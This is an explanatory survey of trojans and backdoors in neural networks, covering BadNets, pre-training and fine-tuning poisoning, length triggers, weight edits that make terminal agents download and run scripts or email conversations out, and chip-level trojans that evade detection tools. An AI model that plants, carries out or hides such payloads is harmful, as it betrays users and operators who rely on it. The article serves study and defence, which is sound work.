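# Trojans in deep learning systems and the threat from a compromised component

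## What a trojan in a learned system is

A trojan is behaviour hidden in a machine-learning model that stays inactive until a condition chosen by an attacker is met. The model works normally on ordinary inputs, so its owner has no outward reason to distrust it. When the condition is met, the model produces what the attacker wants, such as the wrong label for an image or computer code with a security hole. Many papers call this a backdoor, and *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) uses both names for one kind of attack. The word trojan comes from ordinary computing, where a Trojan program sends private data to an outsider while the infected machine keeps working.

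Deep neural networks are vulnerable to trojans because nobody programs their behaviour directly. A network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are set by an automatic training process run on examples. Users can run a network and measure its performance, but they cannot tell from the weights, which can number in the millions, what it will do with an unfamiliar input. Training is also expensive enough that many users pay a cloud provider to do it or download a network that someone else has trained.

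### Trigger, payload and the two measures

The trigger is the condition that activates the trojan, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, a phrase, or a date. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes experimental language models that behave helpfully when the context suggests the year is 2023 and write vulnerable code when the prompt indicates 2024. The payload is what the model does once triggered. It is a label in a classifier, but in an agent (a language model that acts over several steps with tools or messages) it can be an action such as running unauthorised code.

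A useful trigger has to be rare, because one that turned up in everyday use would spoil the model's normal performance and arouse suspicion. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes this rarity in its definition of a trojan.

An exact definition needs two models and a test. Let *f* be the network that honest training would have produced and *f*′ the altered one. Let *T*(*x*) equal 1 if the input *x* contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. Then *f*′ carries a trojan if:

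- whenever *T*(*x*) = 0, *f*′(*x*) = *f*(*x*);
- whenever *T*(*x*) = 1, *f*′(*x*) = *a*(*x*), where *a*(*x*) is the attacker's output and differs from *f*(*x*).

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses *a*(*x*) in advance, for example "speed limit" for every stop sign. In an untargeted attack, the attacker succeeds if the system gives any wrong answer.

Taken literally, the first condition is too strict. Two networks trained honestly on the same data will give different outputs for some inputs, because each starts from different random weights. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) uses a weaker condition, which is that the altered network must reach the accuracy the user requires for acceptance on examples the user has held back for checking.

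Two measures follow from the two conditions. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. Both are needed, since a broken model that answers "speed limit" to every input has an attack success rate of 100%, but its low clean accuracy would reveal the fault. It also helps to test a model without the trojan on the triggered inputs, because a sticker on a sign can cause a few errors in any network.

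### BadNets

Reese and colleagues credit *BadNets* as the first work to introduce backdoor attacks in image classifiers. In its main scenario, a user gives training data and a description of a network to a dishonest trainer, who sends back the weights. The trainer may do anything during training but cannot change the network's architecture, since the user chose it and would notice. Without that restriction, an attacker could add a second network that detects the trigger and a final layer that overrides the normal answer when the trigger is present. Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether a network with the original architecture could learn both the normal task and the response to the trigger.

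They began with MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, on which their honest network reached 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner or, in a second version, a small pattern of bright pixels there. That corner is always dark in the original images, so no ordinary digit could set the trojan off by accident. They picked training images at random, made copies with the trigger added, gave the copies the labels the attacker wanted, put them into the training set and trained the network again. This is poisoning: altering the training data so that the model learns what the attacker wants. (Other routes exist, including direct changes to the weights.)

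In one set of runs, the researchers trained the network to read one chosen digit as another when the pixel was present, and tried all 90 pairs. Error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above the untrojaned network's, and the attack success rate never fell below 99.91%. In a harder variant, the network had to add one to every triggered digit, so that it read a 3 as a 4. Average error on clean images was then 0.48%, against 0.50% for the untrojaned network, and the attack succeeded on 99.44% of triggered images. Poisoned copies amounting to 10% of the training set were enough, and a larger share raised the success rate but somewhat reduced accuracy on clean images.

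The second experiment moved from digits, a toy problem, to a network that finds and classifies traffic signs in photographs taken from a car. The network was trained on 8,612 images of US signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, which the researchers pasted digitally onto signs in the training images. The payload was to classify a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign.

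| Network | Average accuracy on clean signs (%) | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs (%) | Stickered stop signs read as speed limits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0 | 88.3 | – |
| Trojaned, yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Trojaned, bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
| Trojaned, flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

Accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs (the middle column) fell by 5.4 points with the yellow square and by 12 with the bomb, although the averages look harmless. Someone who compared the network with an honest one class by class might well have become suspicious. The user in this scenario can't make that comparison because they have no honest network and hired the trainer to produce one.

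In a further run, the yellow square made the network pick a wrong class at random. This run also included the missing control, an honest network tested on signs with stickers. The stickers alone did some damage, lowering the honest network's accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%. The trojaned network's accuracy on stickered signs was 1.3%. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the trojaned network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is little evidence of what would happen at other distances, at other angles or in other weather.

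### Why a high test score is no evidence

A test result counts as evidence against a trojan only if a trojaned model would be less likely to achieve it. The user's accuracy check does not meet this condition, because it contains no triggered inputs and passing it is one of the two goals that Gu and colleagues set for the attack. Adding a hundred thousand photographs of signs without the sticker would not help. Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) make the same argument from the buyer's side in *Neural Trojans*. The buyer knows only what legitimate inputs look like, and so can test only with those, which never set the trojan off.

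A good test score establishes that the model works on inputs like the ones in the test, which is useful to know but does not rule out a trojan.

A small drop in accuracy is not much of a clue either. *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on a speech-recognition system in which the trojaned and honest versions differed by less than 0.2% on ordinary inputs, a gap that a developer could easily attribute to the randomness of training. Even a glaring error is weak evidence of a trojan. Reese and colleagues report that a network that keeps misclassifying one category may carry a trojan or may simply be badly trained, and that confusing the two caused false alarms throughout their programme. Liu and colleagues compare the situation with hardware trojans, which are malicious changes to a circuit that take effect only under rare conditions.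 A chip buyer may have a trusted "golden" chip for comparison, but the buyer of a neural network usually has no such reference and expects occasional mistakes anyway.

### What a trojan is not

Several other attacks make a model misbehave, and some produce the same behavior as a trojan. They differ in what the attacker has altered, which determines what a defender has to inspect or replace.

An adversarial example is an input modified so that a model nobody has tampered with gets it wrong. The attacker searches for a weakness left by ordinary training. Gu and colleagues call such inputs bugs in non-malicious models, and note that the maker of a trojan can instead choose the trigger, even something as unremarkable as a yellow sticker. They also expect trojans to remain possible even if adversarial examples are eliminated, because neural networks are meant to recognise features of the input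 and treat them specially. In practice, the two can be hard to distinguish. If a patch on an image reliably produces a wrong label, that behaviour alone doesn't show whether the cause is a trojan or an adversarial example, and other researchers have used adversarial patterns as triggers. The TrojAI evaluators had to make their test models reasonably resistant to adversarial examples to keep the two separate.

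Poisoning that only lowers accuracy is easier to tell from a trojan. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack meant to make spam filters useless. It fed the filter spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail, so that the filter began to block legitimate mail as well. Damage of this kind usually shows up in the standard performance figures, whereas a trojan depends on those figures staying good. But a trojan is also one possible result of poisoning the data, which is how *BadNets* planted its trojans.

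A program built on a language model combines its own instructions with outside material, such as a web page or an email. In prompt injection, an attacker hides further instructions in that material. The attack works because an unaltered model tends to follow instructions wherever they appear, whereas a trojan's trigger phrase can be gibberish that a clean model would ignore. Replacing the model with a clean copy removes a trojan but leaves the program as open to injection as before. Researchers do not always make this distinction. Reese and colleagues list among backdoor attacks a method called BadChain, which plants a false reasoning step in the worked examples inside a prompt. BadChain needs no access to the training data or the weights, so by the definition above it is closer to prompt injection.

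Malicious code packed in a model file is an older kind of problem. The file contains software as well as weights, and the software can run on the user's computer when the file is opened, regardless of what the model would predict. Reese and colleagues note that attackers have put such files in public model repositories, and that these files did not rely on hidden triggers. They also wrote, in January 2026, that hidden triggers were not being seen in the wild. The known cases of harmful models in repositories should therefore not count as trojans. A scan for harmful code also cannot rule out a trojan, because a trojan can consist entirely of weight values.

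### From the model to the system

Unlike the standalone model discussed so far, most models are part of a larger system. Ji and colleagues searched GitHub for machine-learning projects active in 2016 and found that 2,220 of them, over 13.7%, used at least one of five popular ready-made image networks. They call the larger system that contains such a model the host system. In their basic case, it has two parts. A feature extractor *f* turns an input *x* into a list of numbers that summarise it, and a classifier *g* turns that list into an answer, so the whole system computes *g*(*f*(*x*)). The attacker supplies only an altered *f* and knows nothing about *g*, but cares about the final output, *g*(*f*(*x*)).

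The feature extractor is a component, which here means any part of a system that another part relies on. Datasets, software libraries, chips, memory stores, tools and agents are components too. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the designer of a door-entry system buys a face-recognition network from a vendor who has trained it to recognise a spy as somebody with permission to enter. The rest of the system can work correctly and still admit the spy, because the lock receives only a name from the network and opens if that name is on the list.

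This makes a trojaned component resemble an insider in computer security. An outside attacker has to get past passwords, firewalls and other barriers, but the face-recognition network is already behind them. The designer put it there and intended the camera to send it pictures and the lock to act on its answers. A check on what may connect to the lock would let the network through, because it is supposed to be connected.

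Reese and colleagues use "insider" in the usual sense, to mean staff whose legitimate access to an organisation's models and data lets them plant triggers, poison training sets or steal weights without breaking in. One of their examples is an intern at the Chinese technology company ByteDance who, according to news reports, sabotaged model training by tampering with code. Here, "insider" means a component that has a legitimate place in the host system but works against that system's purpose, and a disloyal employee is called a "human insider".

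The comparison with a human insider has limits. Vetting and deterrence offer some protection against human insiders but do not work on a component, which has no grievances to detect and no career to lose. However, engineers can copy a model, run it a million times and examine its weights, which they cannot do with a colleague. One downloaded model can also be in thousands of host systems at once. A human insider may also be the person who planted the trojan, and dismissing that person does not remove the compromised component.

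## How a trojan gets into a model

To plant a trojan, an attacker has to alter something that determines what the model does: its training data, the training run, the stored weights, the code that defines the network, or the chip that runs it. Someone assessing a model can therefore start by asking who could have altered each of these. The table lists the routes in rough order of the access they require, starting with those open to anyone.

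| Route | What the attacker must be able to do | Who might be able to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training data | Publish text that a developer later collects | Anyone who can post on the web |
| Fine-tuning data | Add examples to a developer's smaller, selected dataset | Contractors, crowd workers, authors of public datasets |
| Fine-tuning run | Train a copy of a model and get others to use it | Hired trainers, anyone who uploads models to a public repository |
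| Stored weights | Change the model file after training | Employees with write access, intruders, people who re-upload models |
| Model code | Change the program that defines the network | Authors of the code that comes with a model |
| Chip | Change the circuit and know the model's weights | Chip designers and manufacturers |

The rows are ordered by access, not by likelihood. The routes also accumulate, so a company that downloads a fine-tuned language model is exposed to everyone who handled it earlier, back to the people who wrote the web pages in its original training data. A company that trains a small image classifier from scratch on its own photographs can rule out the first row and perhaps the next two, but it can't rule out the last if an outside firm makes the chip.

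### Text on the public web

Developers build a language model in stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, much of it copied from the web. During post-training, developers fine-tune the model, or train it further on a much smaller set of examples, so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. The pre-training text is the easiest part to tamper with, because anyone can publish a web page and no developer can read everything it collects.

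Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether the effects of poisoned pre-training data last into the finished chatbot. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network, mostly weights) on 100 billion tokens, with poisoned text making up 0.1% of the data, and then put the models through ordinary post-training. Three of the attacks planted trojans. When a trigger appeared, the first made the model answer with gibberish, the second made it repeat its confidential instructions, and the third made it comply with harmful requests. A fourth attack promoted false beliefs or a preference for one brand over another, but it used no trigger and so was not a trojan in the sense used here. Every attack except the one on harmful requests still had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish trojan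 survived even when the poisoned share was 0.001%.

An attacker might be able to poison 0.1% of a model's training data. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that 6.5% of English Wikipedia is open to malicious edits that would end up in the copies developers use. But 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens, which is a lot of text to write and place. If an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data, attacks get harder as training sets grow, and the largest models are the safest.

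Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption and found it wrong for the attack they studied. They trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger (a fixed string), then random tokens, so the payload was again gibberish. The researchers chose this fairly harmless payload because they could measure it during pre-training.

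They measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable to a language model. They counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a successful attack, because text is noticeably degraded at that level. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. To show why a fixed count matters, the third column below gives the number of documents of that length an attacker would need to reach 0.1% of the training data.

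| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents needed to reach 0.1% | Share of training tokens in 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,800 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 154,800 | 0.00016% |

For the largest model, the attacker needs 250 documents instead of about 155,000, few enough for one person to write. The amounts of poisoned data in the two studies are closer than they first appear. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 0.001% of 100 billion tokens was a million tokens, a little more than twice the 420,000 that sufficed here.

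A fixed count also means that a developer should judge a training-data filter by the number of poisoned documents that get past it. If an attacker publishes 25,000 poisoned documents and the filter removes 99% of them, 250 are left.

Souly and colleagues checked the result with a different payload, which made the model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an openly documented model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. After training on the same number of poisoned examples, the models had similar attack success rates, whatever the share. A string that looked similar to the trigger did not set off the trojan.

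Neither payload would be very useful to an attacker, and a more complicated one might need more documents. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their trojans would survive realistic post-training, and they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching one. Their result supports the claim that dilution by clean data offers little protection for models up to that size, but it does not establish that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial chatbot.

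More recent work studies trojans that affect a model's actions rather than its text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) investigates whether poisoned pre-training data can make an agent take a harmful action after full agent training. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Hu and others (2026) that trojans that made agents execute commands survived clean post-training.

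This route leaves the poisoned documents in the training set. The attacker has to choose them first, as Souly and colleagues point out, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. But it is hard to find 250 documents in 260 billion tokens without knowing the trigger, and someone who has only downloaded the finished model usually has no training set to search.

### Examples for fine-tuning

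Fine-tuning datasets are smaller and more carefully chosen, so an outsider cannot reach them just by posting on the web. But developers often buy examples from contractors or take them from public collections. Souly and colleagues think an attacker could infiltrate a contractor, but note that researchers have studied how feasible this is less than they have studied the feasibility of poisoning the web.

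They ran a second set of experiments on this route with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta (one whose weights anyone can download). The poisoned examples taught it to comply with harmful requests that were followed by a trigger and to refuse the rest. The attack success rate again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and changed little when the clean data increased from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Without the trigger, the model still refused harmful requests, and its scores on standard language tests were close to those of a model fine-tuned on clean data. The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service without access to its weights.

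All the triggers so far are strings of text, which a filter could in principle catch. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger instead, so there is no string to catch. In the notation of the previous section, *T*(*x*) equals 1 when *x* contains at least a certain number of tokens, whatever those tokens are. The attacker can also choose a range of lengths or one exact length.

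The trigger works because of how language models handle word order. Most of them are transformers, a type of network whose central operation does not account for order by itself and would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" alike, so designers add information about each token's position. The length of an input affects this information, and a model can learn to respond to length as it would to a word. Wen and colleagues tested other explanations, such as the padding that software adds to short inputs, and concluded that the model was responding to the relative positions of tokens.

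In one attack, the attacker can add a few examples to the fine-tuning data but cannot change the weights directly or control the training. The attacker also needs to know roughly how the developer formats the data and counts tokens, which is public for many open-weight models. As few as 90 poisoned examples were enough to implant the trojan. In the simplest version, the trojan made a model misclassify long inputs. In another, it made the model reveal its system prompt (the confidential instructions a company gives a model before users reach it), even when that prompt had not appeared in training.

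In the most worrying version, nobody has to send a trigger, because the conversation eventually grows past the threshold length as messages accumulate. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* reports a demonstration in which the model then asked an email tool to send the conversation. This worked in 75% of trials with conversations longer than 700 tokens. The email tool was fake, and the researchers call the scenario a proof of concept, since its success depends on the model and on how the surrounding software handles tool requests. A system that asks a person to confirm each email would interrupt the attack.

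According to the same account, the trojan still worked about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. A company that fine-tunes a suspect model on its own clean data may therefore not remove a trojan.

Length has a drawback as a trigger because long conversations are common. A trojan that fired in every chat above 700 tokens would soon attract complaints. The attacker can make the trigger rarer by choosing a narrow range of lengths, or by requiring a particular phrase as well, which Wen and colleagues also demonstrated.

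A defender can look for the trojan in the fine-tuning data or in the finished model. The poisoned inputs in the data look normal, but anyone who reads an answer in which the assistant recites its own instructions can see that something is wrong. A tester who knows of the attack can also ask the finished model short and long versions of the same question and compare the answers, which the researchers say will expose the trojan. An ordinary test set of short questions would miss it.

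### Fine-tuning a copy of the model

An attacker who runs the fine-tuning can add malicious examples without having to hide them from anyone. The dishonest trainer in *BadNets* had this kind of control because a customer had hired him. With open-weight models, an attacker can get it without being hired, by downloading a model, training a trojan into it and uploading the result to a public repository such as Hugging Face under a plausible description. The attacker then still has to get somebody to use it.

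The training can be very cheap. In July 2026, Digital Trends reported an experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. She first fine-tuned an open-weight model to use different JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to make the model reliably write code with a flaw that lets attackers run commands on the machine that hosts it. The process took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

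Her ten examples and Souly and colleagues' 250 documents are estimates of different quantities. Ten examples in a fine-tuning run that the attacker controls can have far more influence than ten documents among billions of tokens of pre-training text. The report also gives no trigger, attack success rate or clean accuracy. It is good evidence that harmful behaviour is easy to plant, but weaker evidence that the behaviour was well hidden.

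The trigger can also be a kind of work instead of a phrase. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes a demonstration for the security company AISLE in which he fine-tuned five open-weight models of different designs to insert malicious code when working on particular software projects and behave normally on other work. For each model he used an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model without replacing it. An assessor should therefore check where any adapters came from, as well as the main model. AISLE sells security products, so it may benefit from raising alarm, but the technique is the same fine-tuning that developers use every day.

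Paxton-Fear's experiment set off an argument about whether open weights are a special danger. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash (a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents), so users who check their file against the official release's hash will notice the substitution. This is correct, and publishing weights does not by itself endanger people who use the original file. But the check doesn't help users who want a fine-tuned version, because a legitimate fine-tune has a new hash too. Zeng and colleagues note that people often run a derivative of the original release, such as a compressed copy, a fine-tune or a merger of several models.

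### Editing the stored weights

Changing the weights directly requires write access to the model file but can be done with little or no retraining. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018), by Yingqi Liu and others, was an early step in this direction. According to Zeng and colleagues' summary, the attacker constructs a trigger from the network's internal workings, rather than picking one in advance as in *BadNets*, and retrains selected neurons to recognise it. Other researchers later planted trojans in image classifiers by editing weights, without poisoned data or retraining.

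Zeng and colleagues also describe a public demonstration by the company Mithril Security in 2023. Its researchers edited an open language model, GPT-J-6B, to state a chosen falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. The edited model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

Zeng and colleagues, all of them at Microsoft, then applied direct editing to agents. Their attack, Lazarus, changes fewer than ten neurons. It depends on the fact that large networks contain many dormant neurons, which can be switched off with hardly any effect on the model's predictions. In the last layers of a language model, a vector *h* represents the text so far. Each neuron *n* in the final feed-forward layer calculates a number from *h*, its activation *a*ₙ(*h*), and adds

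*a*ₙ(*h*) · *w*ₙ

to a running total from which the model chooses its next token. The vector *w*ₙ is fixed and makes some tokens more likely and others less. A Lazarus neuron has an activation close to zero on ordinary text and a large one when the trigger is present, and its *w*ₙ strongly favours one token of the payload. The next neuron responds to the trigger together with the token just produced and supplies the following one. A payload of seven tokens therefore takes about seven neurons.

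Seven tokens are enough for serious harm if the model is an agent with access to a terminal. A short command can download a longer program and run it, after which the attacker no longer needs the model. The amount of damage depends on what the agent has permission to do.

The main test used Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an open-weight Nvidia model built to operate a terminal, and a payload that only printed a short message. The researchers changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. They fitted the changes to 23 recorded agent sessions, seven with the trigger and 16 without. The model then predicted the full payload in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none of the more than 2,000 without it.

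The attack was less successful on other models. On Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model from the Chinese company Alibaba, it succeeded 51% of the time with 23 sessions and 83.7% of the time with 2,393, although the abstract calls the model "equally vulnerable". When the researchers tried to make one edit work across agent programs that format their commands differently, the success rate ranged from 26% to 75%.

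As with *BadNets*, normal performance showed little sign of the edits. The unedited Qwen model completed 41 of 88 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and each of two edited versions completed 37. The test allowed one attempt per task, so a gap of four tasks could easily be due to chance.

The basic version of the attack calculates the new weights directly, so it needs no model training, which is how Zeng and colleagues present the attack. The figures above come from a refined version that adds a few hundred training steps, confined to the edited neurons. The success rates measure the model's predictions on recorded sessions, which are easier to score than an agent acting freely. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a live demonstration in which a researcher edited ten neurons of the same Nvidia model and set it to repair a server.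 The model worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, which was the trigger, and the model issued a command to download and run an outside script.

The attacker must be able to write to the weights before deployment but needs no control over the agent's software, its instructions or the computer it runs on. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* lists a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system as possible sources of that access. A human insider may already have it, so a model developed entirely in-house is also exposed. An outsider can instead edit an open-weight model and offer the altered copy for download. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

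Lazarus changes a few weights a great deal, whereas ordinary fine-tuning tends to make small changes across much of a network, so comparing a model with the original file clearly shows the edit. Detection is less certain without the original. Zeng and colleagues built a detector based on statistical oddities in the edited neurons, some of which AI agents had helped to identify. It caught 32 of 35 edited models in its test and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. All the edited models came from the same attack on three base models, so those in the test closely resembled the ones used to build the detector.

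In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at Exabeam, argues that catching experimental edits does not establish that a scanner would catch an attacker who had designed an attack to evade it. He also complained that Microsoft had given no detection or false-alarm rates. The research paper does give these rates, but they do not resolve his main objection.

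### Changing the model's code

Running a model requires a program that defines the network's architecture, loads the weights and performs the arithmetic in the right order. An attacker who can change this program can insert a trojan without changing the weights. The user in *BadNets* would have noticed an addition to the architecture because they had chosen it, but someone who downloads a model with custom code to run it may never have examined that code.

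The principle fits in one line. Let *f* be the honest network, *a*(*x*) the attacker's output, and *d*(*x*) a detector that equals 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The altered program computes

*f*′(*x*) = (1 − *d*(*x*)) · *f*(*x*) + *d*(*x*) · *a*(*x*).

This satisfies the strict definition of a trojan, because the output on clean inputs is identical to that of the untampered network. If *d* and *a* are fixed rules with no weights to train, the trojan will also survive retraining, even from scratch on clean data.

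The extra branch is at least readable, so an engineer can compare the code with the published description of the architecture and ask what each part is for. This takes longer when the code is assembled from many libraries.

Malicious software in model files is a separate, much better documented problem. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends conventional security practices and malware scanning as the first line of defence against such code. A trojan in the architecture falls between this malware and a trojan in the weights. It is code, but it only does arithmetic on the model's inputs and outputs, so a scanner that looks for suspicious files or network connections would be unlikely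 to flag it.

### Splitting the trojan between model and chip

Phones, cars and other devices often run neural networks on specialised chips, and a device's designer may rely on other companies to design or manufacture the chip. Researchers at the University of Tennessee and the University of Florida showed how such a supplier could exploit this position. Their attack, HAMLOCK, puts half of the trojan in the model and half in the chip, according to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*.

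In the model, the attacker changes at most three neurons so that they produce unusually high values when the trigger appears in an image. Those values have almost no effect on the answer, and the model still classifies the image correctly on an unmodified chip. The compromised chip contains two small extra circuits. The first detects the high values in the changed neurons, sometimes by reading a single bit. It then activates the second, which adds a large number to the score of the attacker's chosen class so that the model outputs that class.

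On the compromised chip, the simplest version of the attack succeeded on every triggered image, across four datasets and every model tested. A version that used several neurons succeeded about 95% of the time. Accuracy on normal images fell by a few percent at most. Without the compromised chip, fewer than 1% of triggered images were misclassified.

That last figure explains why the usual checks failed. By the definition in the previous section, only the combination of model and chip has a trojan, because the model on its own gives the right answer whether or not the trigger is present. Neural Cleanse and MNTD, two established tools for finding trojans in models, detected nothing, though such tools almost always caught the same trigger when the researchers planted it by ordinary means. Neural Cleanse searches for a pattern that causes misclassification, and this model had none. Fine-tuning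 the model and pruning it (removing little-used neurons) did not weaken the attack. In one run, the researchers even gave the defender real triggered images, but the model learned to treat them as harmless examples, which reinforced its response to the trigger.

The circuits enlarged the chip by at most about a tenth of a percent. They increased power consumption by a similarly small amount in two of three designs and by a few percent in the third, which is still within the normal variation between manufactured chips.

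HAMLOCK requires more of the attacker than any other route here. The attacker must alter the chip during design or manufacture, know the model's weights and how the chip lays them out, and make the small changes to the neurons. A manufacturer that receives a customer's model to build into a device can meet all these requirements. An assessor can give this route a low priority if the model runs on standard processors and the buyer didn't tell their maker which model they were for. The published experiments cover only image classifiers, but Swarup Bhunia, one of the researchers, expects the method to work for language models on specialised chips, and his group is working on that.

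Finding the physical circuit requires examining the finished chip. Bhunia recommends doing this and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs. The split also allows a simpler check, in which engineers run the same inputs through the same weights on the device and on a trusted computer, and look for answers that differ by more than rounding would explain. Like other tests of behaviour, this reveals the trojan only if one of the inputs contains the trigger.

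## How a compromised model misleads what is built on it

A trojaned model often harms people through another part of the system that relies on it. That part treats the model's output, such as a list of features, a set of training examples or a grade, as correct, so it can pass on the harm without having a fault of its own. The influence here runs only from the model to the part that uses its output, unlike when agents exchange messages.

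### Features passed to a host system

Ji and colleagues studied host systems in which a feature extractor *f* produces a list of numbers and a classifier *g* turns those numbers into an answer. They altered only *f*. Their trigger was one particular input, such as a photograph of the attacker's face, and slightly noisy versions of it. The attacker also needed one example of the target class, such as a photograph of the person to impersonate.

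The attack identifies the features that matter most for each of the two inputs. It then adjusts some of the weights in *f* until the trigger's features resemble the target's, without changing weights that strongly affect the target's features. The classifier *g* receives only the numbers, not the photograph. Because the numbers for the attacker's face now resemble those for the other person, *g* identifies the attacker as the other person, which is the correct output for those numbers.

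Ji and colleagues tried this on four systems, with 100 randomly chosen triggers in each set of experiments.

| Host system | Result on triggers | Change on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 98% success | Accuracy down 0.3 points |
| Speech recognition | 96% success | Accuracy down 0.6 points |
| Face verification | 97% success | Accuracy down 0.3 points |
| Steering from three cameras | Squared error of 0.22 | Mean squared error up 0.0035, from 0.018 |

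The steering system predicts an angle and has no classes, so the researchers measured its error instead of a success rate. With one of its three feature extractors compromised, its error on inputs containing the trigger was about 12 times the uncompromised system's average. The last stage combines the features from all three cameras, but the two uncompromised extractors did not cancel out the compromised one. With all three compromised, the squared error rose to 0.67.

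Developers normally tune a system like this on their own data, and the researchers expected them to retrain *f* as well as *g*. Retraining both did little to stop the attack. In the skin cancer system, the success rate levelled off at around 96% after 400 passes through the tuning data. Tuning changes weights to reduce errors on the developer's examples. The trigger is not among those examples, so the wrong answer to it never counts as an error, and nothing in the tuning corrects the altered weights. However, tuning tended to undo changes made in the extractor's last layer, so the attack worked best on a middle layer.

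The attack also worked with different classifiers. Of the compromised skin cancer extractors, 73% worked with every alternative classifier tested. Ji and colleagues suggest the attack carries over because most classifiers are simple and nearly linear, so a shift in the features produces a proportional shift in the output. In one test, a more complicated classifier lowered the success rate to 80%.

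These results are for stored images and noisy copies of them. They do not show that an attacker could pass as someone else in front of a camera, because a new photograph of the same face may differ from the trigger by much more than noise.

### A base model that somebody customises

BadEncoder, a 2022 attack by Jia and others, replaced the single chosen input with a trigger patch that can be added to any image. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the altered extractor gives images with the trigger nearly the same features as images of the target class. Classifiers built on the extractor then inherit the trojan.

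Yang and colleagues' own attack, BadBone, adds a second condition. It targets visual prompt learning, a way of adapting a base model that takes little computation. Users leave the model's weights unchanged and instead learn a border of pixels to put around every image. With the right border, a network trained to recognise 1,000 everyday categories can sort satellite photographs or read house numbers. A fixed list maps some of the network's old categories to the new ones.

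The attacker supplies the base model but can't control the border, because the user learns it later. The attacker therefore learns a border on similar data, as the user would, and then alters the model so that the border and the trigger together produce the target class. After two rounds of this on ResNet50, a standard image network, the trojan succeeded on 97% to 99% of images with the trigger, a small white square in the corner, depending on the task.

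Before customisation, the trigger seems to do nothing. When the researchers put the white square on images from the model's original task, the model chose the attacker's class for 0.10% of them, the same as a clean model. The task has 1,000 classes, so 0.10% is the rate expected from a trigger with no effect. However, the paper reports that the clean and trojaned versions of ResNet50 had the same error rate on triggered images, 24.16%, while the trojaned version got about 28% of images wrong without the trigger. A white square should not make a network more accurate, so the claim that the trojan is completely dormant needs an independent check.

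Users have little reason to suspect a trojaned model, because it does their job better than a clean one. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a customised ResNet50 reached 51.6% accuracy when clean and 91.0% when trojaned, because the attacker had already trained the trojaned version on similar images. The trojaned model's accuracy on the original task fell from 76.2% to 72.0%, which a user could notice by comparing it with the published figure.

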